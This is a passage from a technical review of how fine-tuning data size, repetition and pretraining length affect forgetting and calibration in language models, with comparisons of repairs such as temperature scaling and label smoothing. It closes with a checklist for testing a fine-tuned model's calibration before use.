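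Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early or training fewer parameters cannot avoid forgetting, because both also leave the new task less well learned. Bethune and colleagues' results are broadly compatible with this, since a larger dataset lets a model reach a lower loss on the new domain and forget more in the process. But the line relating loss on the new task to forgetting describes one training recipe. Mixing in 1% of general text changes that relationship, removing most of the forgetting while leaving the loss on the new domain almost unchanged.

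The learning rate also matters. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters on conversations, using a range of learning rates. Among models with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more accuracy on six general tests. They argue that this happens because larger steps change the model's internal representations faster than they reduce the loss. They matched the models only on training loss, so the models may have differed in how well they handled new conversations.

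The two datasets in Kalajdzievski's study are also a poor test of how data shift affects forgetting. The instructions probably resemble the model's earlier training data more than the news does, yet forgetting rose faster with the instructions. This may be because the news is closer to the Wikipedia text used to evaluate the model. Also, training for 260 steps with 32 examples each requires 8,320 examples, or about 83 from each news article. Kalajdzievski calls the examples unique, but they must have been very short or have overlapped heavily.

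### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

The amount of pretraining data matters too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, on the same conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and no better than one trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

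The decline did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model may not have trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger model stopped training at about 430. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

A standard approximation helps to explain why more pretraining could have this effect. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning as

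$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is how far the weights have moved and $\kappa$ is the curvature, which describes how steeply the loss climbs in that direction. Moving the weights twice as far quadruples the forgetting, and doubling the curvature doubles it. A larger fine-tuning set increases the distance by allowing more steps. A longer pretraining run appears to increase the curvature. The approximation holds only for small changes, and Su and Zhang's results on forgotten facts show how badly such reasoning can fail over a whole training run.

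Springer and colleagues tested this sensitivity in small models by adding random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate can compensate, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Even with the best rate for each new task, very long pretraining led to higher final perplexity on general text for four of six tasks and worse performance on the new task for two. In their theoretical analysis of a simple linear network, more pretraining eventually makes the tuned network worse at the old task if the new task is different enough and nothing restrains the weights.

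Rofin and colleagues argue that the cause is the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, rather than the number of tokens alone. SmolLM3, one of the models they studied, kept a constant rate for most of its pretraining. Checkpoints from that period forgot similar amounts when fine-tuned. Forgetting increased suddenly once the developers began to lower the rate, and an estimate of the curvature rose at the same time. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

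The final learning rate alone also can't explain why sensitivity increases with longer training, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found the increase. But a longer run on the same kind of schedule spends more steps at low rates, so training length and time at low rates could each be part of the explanation.

If high curvature is the problem, pretraining could be designed to avoid it. Watts and colleagues tried this in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. One method computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers the model towards weights that tolerate small changes. After a 60-million-parameter model trained this way was fine-tuned on code, its loss on general text had risen by 0.1 nats, compared with 0.5 nats for an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning loss. The advantage grew with longer pretraining.

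Forgetting was smallest when the new data was general instructions, which the researchers think are closer to the pretraining text. Lowering the learning rate over a shorter period at the end of pretraining also reduced forgetting. Using the last 5% of pretraining reduced it most, although using the last 20% gave the best pretrained model.

More forgetting does not always mean a worse final model. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, fine-tuned 108 small models on code and found that they all ended with similar log loss on their pretraining data. The better models forgot more only because they started with lower loss. This differs from overtraining as Springer and colleagues define it, in which the stronger starting model ends up worse than the weaker one.

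### Calibration with more examples

None of these studies of forgetting measured calibration, and few studies of calibration vary the size of the dataset. Those that do have to separate three quantities:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{different examples} \times \text{passes over the data}}{\text{examples per step}}$$

A larger dataset means more training steps if the number of passes stays fixed, or fewer passes if the number of steps stays fixed. Researchers can't change dataset size alone, so they need several comparisons.

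*Confident in a Confidence Score* tested 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, with training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. When the number of passes through the data was fixed, dataset size had a statistically significant effect on how well confidence ranked the answers in 31 combinations. When training was fixed at 2,500 steps, it had one in 13. Larger datasets mean more training steps when passes are fixed, so some of the apparent effect of dataset size probably came from longer training.

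These counts are weak evidence of how large the effect is. With only three runs per setting and a strict correction for 216 comparisons, the test would miss many real differences. The comparisons also overlap, because they apply 12 scores to the same 18 model-task pairs, so all 13 significant results could come from two or three pairs. As noted earlier, the study's measure also can't detect overconfidence.

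### More examples or fewer repeats?

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, report expected calibration error (ECE). Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters and chooses between named options, such as which department should handle a message. It gives each option a probability and writes no text. They trained it on between 143 and 2,818 examples, always with four passes over the data, and tested it on 1,065 others.

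Accuracy rose from 74.3% with the smallest set to 86.9% with the largest, but ECE did not rise or fall steadily. It was 6.7% with 143 examples, 9.6% with 281 (a tenth of the data), 4.1% with 564 (a fifth) and 7.0% with the full dataset. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because the figure for a tenth of the data comes from one run, and the two runs with a fifth of the data differed by more than 2 points.

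Khan and Misri then trained on two of the smaller sets for many more passes, so that the number of steps was about the same as for the full set:

| Examples | Passes | Steps | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 78.7% | 5.3% |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6% | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9% | 7.0% |

With four passes, ECE stayed between 5% and 7% in these runs, although the largest set had 20 times as many examples as the smallest. With about 160 steps, it fell from 20.6% to 7.0% as the number of examples grew. The number of steps alone doesn't explain the higher ECE on smaller sets, because the full set had just as many steps. The likely cause is repetition, as the earlier example of the repeated leaflet suggests. The extra passes also brought little benefit, since neither gain in accuracy was statistically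 significant.

A simple calculation supports this reading. Suppose a model learns from the leaflets how often "daily" follows "Take one tablet", and the true figure is 90%. The frequency in a sample of 100 leaflets will typically be off by about 3 points, and in a sample of 2,000 by less than 1. If the model has only one frequency to learn, a small sample alone causes only a modest error. An error of 20 points is more likely to come from memorizing individual examples. But a real task involves many frequencies, and with 143 examples, Laya had only about four for each possible answer.

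These results may not carry over to models that write text. Laya's training method is designed to improve calibration, and it adjusts the model's confidence at the end using a tenth of the training examples. For the smallest set, that tenth is only 14 examples, so part of the high ECE may come from a poor adjustment. Each longer run was done only once.

Wrong labels had the opposite effect from repetition. When Khan and Misri replaced 10% of the labels in the full set with random wrong ones, accuracy hardly changed, but the model's average confidence went from 6.6 points above its accuracy to 4.6 points below it. ECE did not reveal this reversal, moving only from 7.0% to 6.4%. With 40% wrong labels, the model was underconfident by 24 points. The final adjustment used the same faulty labels, so it may have caused some of the underconfidence.

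### Size, shift and calibration together

None of the studies cited here reports calibration while varying both the size of the fine-tuning set and a measured data shift. Bethune and colleagues come closest to varying both, but they did not measure the distance between domains and they report only log loss. *Confident in a Confidence Score* varies dataset size and measures how similar test questions are to the training examples, but in separate analyses. Khan and Misri drew all their test examples from the same source as their training examples, so their study has no shift between the two.

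The law of forgetting can't fill the gap, because a rise in log loss does not reveal what happened to calibration. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Fine-tuning could change it in either of these ways:

| | Confidence | Right answers | Rise in log loss | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model becomes less accurate and less sure | 70% | 70% | 0.29 nats | none |
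| Model becomes surer but no more accurate | 99% | 90% | 0.14 nats | 9 points |

The first change raises log loss twice as much as the second, but only the second harms calibration. The model trained on mathematics could therefore be well calibrated on general text despite its large rise in log loss, and the model trained on Wikipedia could be somewhat overconfident despite its small rise.

The separate results suggest a problem for anyone with a small dataset from a distant domain. The model has a lot to learn, so it needs many training steps, and with few examples it has to repeat them. That should make overconfidence more likely. Collecting more data would reduce the repetition but move the best checkpoint later, which increases forgetting unless the developer mixes in general text. Nobody has tested this combination directly.

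## How can calibration be kept or restored?

Developers can often restore calibration with a modest set of labelled questions, but the fix may not work on other kinds of questions. The simplest methods rescale a finished model's probabilities, while others change the fine-tuning so that the model becomes less overconfident. Some methods that limit forgetting may also protect calibration, though there is much less evidence for this.

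### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularized it as a repair for neural networks, after finding that this very simple method was often the most effective one. A logit equals the log of the token's probability plus a constant that cancels in the softmax, so the new probabilities are

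$$p_v(T) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} = \frac{p_v^{1/T}}{\sum_u p_u^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature doesn't change their order, so the top token and the accuracy on multiple-choice questions stay the same.

In the tablet example, the model tuned on leaflets is 20 points overconfident on general text. A temperature of 2 means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling:

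| Next token | Tuned model | Square root | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 0.90 | 0.949 | 0.69 |
| once | 0.08 | 0.283 | 0.21 |
| twice | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.10 |

The true frequencies on general text are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so this is almost exactly right.

To find the best temperature, a developer takes labelled examples that the model has not trained on and picks the $T$ with the lowest average log loss. Writing $\beta$ for $1/T$, the loss on an example with right answer $y$ is $-\beta z_y + \ln\sum_u e^{\beta z_u}$, and its slope is

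$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \sum_u p_u z_u - z_y$$

At the best temperature, this slope averages zero over the examples. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the average log loss then equals the average entropy, so the model is as uncertain overall as its results justify. The loss is convex in $\beta$, which makes the best temperature easy to find. For the tablet example, the search gives a temperature of 1.95, which lowers the log loss on general text from 0.97 to 0.80 nats.

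Mattei and Loureiro also explain why temperature scaling, though crude, is hard to improve on. Many alternatives multiply the logits by a matrix and add a constant to each. Temperature scaling is the only method of this kind that never changes the model's top answer, so a more flexible method that also preserves it must be nonlinear.

Fitting the temperature on a very small set of examples can make calibration worse. If the model answers all of them correctly, log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fit pushes the model's confidence to 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little regularization.

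Changing the temperature doesn't change which single token or option is most likely, but it can change which meaning is. Suppose a model gives "daily" 0.55, "twice" 0.25 and "two" 0.20, where "two" begins "two times a day". One dose a day is the more likely meaning. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26, so two doses a day is now more likely. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which lowering the temperature at each step can increase the variety of the whole text. Anyone using semantic confidence should therefore sample new answers at the new temperature and check accuracy again.

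### Why one temperature can fail on another domain

A single temperature corrects the average overconfidence on the examples used to fit it, but it can't calibrate the tuned model in the tablet example on both general text and leaflets. The model was already calibrated on leaflets, where "daily" follows 90% of the time. The temperature of 1.95 that corrects its overconfidence on general text also lowers its confidence in "daily" on leaflets to 0.70, which makes it underconfident there by 20 points.

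Adjusting the temperature also cannot add information that the model's confidence lacks. Model B, described earlier, gave 75% confidence to easy and hard questions alike. Any temperature would move both to the same new value, so the confidence would still be wrong for at least one group.

Temperature scaling can worsen calibration when the model is tested on a different kind of question from those used to fit the temperature. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on open-ended medical questions, fitted a temperature on questions from the same dataset, and tested the model on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.9% to 58.6%. Accuracy was 73.6%, so overconfidence could account for at most 26.4 percentage points of that error, and the rest must have been underconfidence.

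The change in answer format may have contributed as much as the change of subject. Confidence in an open-ended answer was measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, while a multiple-choice answer depends mainly on one letter. If that letter's probability is calculated over the whole vocabulary, a high temperature can greatly reduce it. Suppose the letter has a probability of 0.999 and 10,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. At a temperature of 2, the letter's probability falls to 0.24 because the other tokens together outweigh it. Rescaling only the four valid options avoids this.

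When Wang and colleagues both trained and tested on multiple-choice questions, the temperature usually helped a little, even on new subjects, and did no such damage.

### A separate temperature for each token

Another weakness of a single temperature fitted to ordinary text is that most tokens in an answer don't carry the fact the user wants. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a small extra network to choose a temperature at each position. Its input is the language model's last hidden state, from which the model computes its logits. Each position still has only one temperature, so its most likely token never changes.

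They trained this network on general instructions and answers with an unusual loss. When the model's top token is right, the loss rewards confidence in it. When the top token is wrong, the loss rewards spreading probability evenly over the vocabulary. A weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. If the top token is right with frequency $a$, and the network could choose any probability for it, the best choice would be about

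$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,(1-a)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the confidence equals $a$, as calibration requires. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a token that is right 70% of the time would get a confidence of only 61%.

The table shows ECE for two chat models tuned with RLHF:

| Model | Test | No repair | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
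| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

These are good results for a method fitted without any of the test datasets. But the single temperature was also fitted on general instructions, so the comparison does not show how well a single temperature would have done if fitted on examples from each test. The method barely helped Qwen on TriviaQA. For a larger Llama 2 model on the same dataset, it had a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature (0.061 against 0.065) but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185).

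Developers who still have the pretrained model can also use it to score the tuned model's answers. In the 2026 experiments by Tan and colleagues described earlier, this removed most of the calibration error on TriviaQA but left a good deal on Natural Questions. The method requires running a second model.

### Softening the training targets

Label smoothing acts during fine-tuning. It takes a small share $\epsilon$ of the probability away from the usual one-hot target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible tokens:

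$$L = -\sum_k \left((1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\epsilon}{K}\right)\ln p_k$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and three tokens, the target for the right token is 0.933. A model trained repeatedly on the leaflet with "once" would stop at that probability instead of approaching 1. This reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it, since only 8% of leaflets use "once". Smoothing can also make a model underconfident if it would otherwise learn the true frequencies. On general text, it would lower the probability of "daily" that minimizes the loss from 0.70 to 0.66.

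Applying the same smoothing to every example ignores what the model already knew. Wang and colleagues had found that training on known facts causes more overconfidence than training on unknown ones, so they designed a method, CogCalib, that restrains confidence only on the known examples. It works as follows:

1. Train the model briefly so that it learns the style of the answers.
2. On a set of examples with known answers, find the log loss that best separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.
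3. During training, add a penalty on confidence to every example whose log loss is below this threshold. Use ordinary log loss for the rest.
4. Update the threshold regularly, because the model keeps learning.

The threshold sorted multiple-choice examples with about 99% accuracy and open-ended questions with about 84%. Sorting the multiple-choice examples is easier than it sounds, because an option with more than half the probability must be the model's top choice.

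Wang and colleagues tried three penalties, including label smoothing and a reward for higher entropy. On average, CogCalib reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar accuracy. The table shows ECE, in percent, for a model trained on OpenBookQA:

| Test questions | Ordinary SFT | One temperature | CogCalib, label smoothing | CogCalib, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
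| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.5 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.0 | 15.9 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| MMLU business | 18.4 | 16.1 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| MMLU psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

The improvement carried over to new subjects, though a good deal of error remained on psychology. Label smoothing worked better on OpenBookQA itself, while the entropy reward worked better on the subjects furthest from it. The method doesn't estimate how often the model is right in a new domain, so the right penalty and strength there have to be found by testing.

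Separating known from unknown examples mattered mainly for accuracy. When Wang and colleagues penalized confidence on all examples, or on a random selection of the same size, the model learned the new task less well.

The advantage over temperature scaling may be smaller than it appears in the table. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the temperature-scaled model had an accuracy of 90.1% and an ECE of 7.7%. If that error came from overconfidence, the model was still about 98% confident on average. Its log loss would then be far above its entropy, so the temperature can't have been close to the best one for those questions.

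### Retraining after preference tuning

Developers who download a chat model usually can't change how it was tuned, but they can add a short round of training at the end. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. The simplest version of their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is SFT on multiple-choice questions, with log loss on the letter of the right answer. They made five passes over 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical dataset.

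They tested the result on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge. The table shows ECE in percent, with the ARC-Challenge figure second:

| Model | Before | One temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5 / 12.1 | 11.3 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 / 8.5 | 6.0 / 2.2 | 3.8 / 3.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 11.6 | 5.4 / 2.3 |
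| Mistral 7B | 20.1 / 13.2 | 8.0 / 9.9 | 6.5 / 4.2 |

Retraining worked better than temperature scaling on familiar questions for all four models, but on ARC-Challenge each method did better on two of them. When Xiao and colleagues instead measured error across the probabilities of all four options, temperature scaling was better on familiar questions for every model. Retraining might therefore suit someone who uses only the top answer's confidence better than someone who also needs the other probabilities.

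In the same comparison, label smoothing reduced Mistral's ECE only from 20.1% to 18.7%. This is odd because the more successful method used unsmoothed training targets, which should raise confidence. Differences in training settings may explain part of the gap.

A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions and adds a calibration penalty. Before each pass, it sorts the training examples into bins by confidence and calculates the accuracy in each bin. That accuracy becomes the target for the probability the model gives its top option. Used alone, this penalty drove the model to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%, so it must be combined with log loss to keep the answers useful.

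With both losses, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on familiar questions, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge. The gain on familiar questions is surprisingly large for 3,000 examples, and near-duplicates between the training and test questions are one possible cause. ECE on familiar questions was 9.0%, worse than with the simpler version.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can't be perfectly calibrated above some level of accuracy. This can't be a strict limit on ordinary calibration, because any model would be calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, though that confidence wouldn't show which answers are more likely to be right.

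### Limiting drift

The most direct evidence that keeping a model close to its starting point helps calibration comes from He and colleagues. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on a task, they also had it fill in masked words in Wikipedia text from its pretraining corpus. The targets were the pretrained model's own probabilities, so the training penalized KL(starting‖tuned) on that text. They compared this with methods that hold back changes in the weights. These are the results on Twitter sentence pairs for models trained on Quora questions:

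| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.2% | 10.1% |
| LoRA | 85.5% | 8.6% |
| Penalty on changes in the weights | 85.3% | 8.0% |
| Randomly resetting weights to their old values | 83.7% | 5.8% |
| Matching the pretrained model's predictions | 86.5% | 1.3% |

Controlling the model's predictions worked much better here than controlling its weights. The gain was smaller on HellaSWAG, where ECE fell from 8.8% to 5.2%, and ECE on the training task rose slightly. LoRA made calibration worse on that task. The method also needs pretraining text, which many developers don't have. RoBERTa is a small model from 2019 that chooses labels in these tests, so the result may not apply to chat models that write answers.

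RLHF usually includes a KL penalty in the other direction. In the earlier two-answer calculation, a stronger penalty left the tuned model less overconfident, which is a theoretical reason to expect better calibration. But the earlier experiments on KL penalties and on mixing in pretraining text measured forgetting, so they don't establish whether either method improves calibration.

Another approach is to train on text to which the model already assigns high probability. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* compares three ways to do this. The model can write its own answers, and the developer keeps the correct ones. The model can rephrase the reference answers in its own words (self-distillation). Or the developer can keep the reference answers but skip every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means the model gave it a probability below 0.4.

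The table shows the relative change in performance after training Llama 3 8B Instruct on programming problems:

| Training text | Programming | Average of other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Rephrased answers | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| The model's own correct answers | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Reference answers, unlikely tokens skipped | +3.2% | −0.2% |

Skipping tokens worked about as well as using the model's own answers and needed minutes of preparation instead of 17 hours. All three methods greatly reduced forgetting, but these figures don't measure calibration, which skipping tokens could harm. On the leaflets, "once" and "twice" have starting probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, so they would be skipped every time. The model would then train only on "daily", and log loss would push its probability towards 1, although 10% of leaflets use another word.

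Keeping only the model's own correct answers creates a bias much like that of training only on known facts, because it removes the cases from which the model would have learned how often it is wrong. Developers who use these methods to protect old abilities should therefore test calibration separately.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Users of a closed model may see only the confidence it states in words or numbers. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence more accurately. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and recorded the share that agreed with the most common one. They then set the target confidence to the measured accuracy of answers with that level of agreement. For example, if nine of ten samples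 agree and such answers are right 60% of the time, the model learns to state about 60%.

The model trained on its own most common answer, right or wrong, so its accuracy hardly changed. After training, it could state a confidence without generating extra samples. The results for GPT-4.1-mini were:

| Test | Training questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | same source | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
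| GSM8K | same source | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | same source | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | the three sources above | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | the three sources above | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA | the three sources above | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

Calibration improved dramatically on new questions from the training sources, partly because it was so poor to begin with. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if at least three-quarters of its answers are wrong. The gains were modest on unfamiliar sources, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse even though ranking answers by confidence separated right from wrong better than before.

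A further experiment by Steyvers and colleagues helps to explain the difference. When they trained the model to state the raw level of agreement among samples, AUROC was about the same, but ECE on the three training sources was between 0.23 and 0.37. The model could therefore rank its answers using agreement alone, but to be well calibrated it also needed to learn how agreement relates to accuracy. That relationship can differ between subjects. For example, samples may agree strongly on a common misconception, so a model that learned the relationship from trivia could be badly calibrated on TruthfulQA.

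Training on one confidence task did not improve performance on another, either. Separate models trained to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly were no better at stating a numerical confidence for a single question, and the reverse was also true. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks lowered its ECE to 0.15 in medicine and law and 0.13 on TruthfulQA, which was still above the original 0.10. Llama was worse at comparing questions after training on both tasks than after training on comparisons alone.

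### Sampling from a stated distribution

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, May 2026) uses "calibration" for a different skill. The researchers asked models for random numbers from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread. A model is calibrated in this sense if its answers, over many separate requests, follow the requested distribution. A model could do this perfectly and still be overconfident in its answers to medical questions.

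Researchers fine-tuned 12 models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. One method gave the model the exact target probability of every next token. Another used ordinary SFT on many random draws for each prompt. Both reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four. The success of ordinary SFT supports the earlier argument that a model learns frequencies from varied examples, whereas repeating one example pushes its probability toward 1.

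After training on numbers, most models also gave more varied answers when asked to name a random city or animal. But arithmetic scores on GSM8K fell, as did general ability in many of the smaller models. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short, direct answers may discourage reasoning. Their method might help with the loss of diversity after fine-tuning, but whether it improves confidence in factual answers needs a separate test.

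### Checking a fine-tuned model before use

Since every repair can fail in a new setting, the final check has to use questions from the domain where people will use the model. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Fix the setting.** Choose the prompt, answer format, sampling settings and measure of confidence that the finished system will use. A good result for the probability of a letter says little about confidence the model states in words.

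2. **Collect and divide the questions.** Gather labelled questions that resemble real use and keep them out of fine-tuning. Use some to fit the repair and save the rest for the final test. Split them by source, such as by patient or document, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides.

3. **Allow for chance.** With 1,000 test questions in ten equal bins, and about 80% of answers right in each, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 3 points. With 200 questions, it would show about 7.

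4. **Compare the model before and after fine-tuning.** Use the same questions for both and record accuracy, log loss, ECE and AUROC. Also subtract accuracy from average confidence to see the direction of the error.

5. **Look at groups separately.** Check each subject, language and type of question that matters. Overconfidence in one group can hide underconfidence in another.

6. **Try one temperature first.** Fit it on the questions set aside for that purpose and confirm that log loss and entropy roughly match. If some groups remain overconfident while others become underconfident, fit a temperature for each group or change the training.

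7. **Test the decision the system will make.** If it acts automatically above 90% confidence, count how many answers pass and how many of those are wrong. Refit any conformal thresholds too, because the old ones belong to the old model.

8. **Repeat the check after changes.** New fine-tuning, a different prompt or lower-precision weights can all alter the probabilities. Labelling a small random sample of real questions from time to time will also show whether users have started asking something new.
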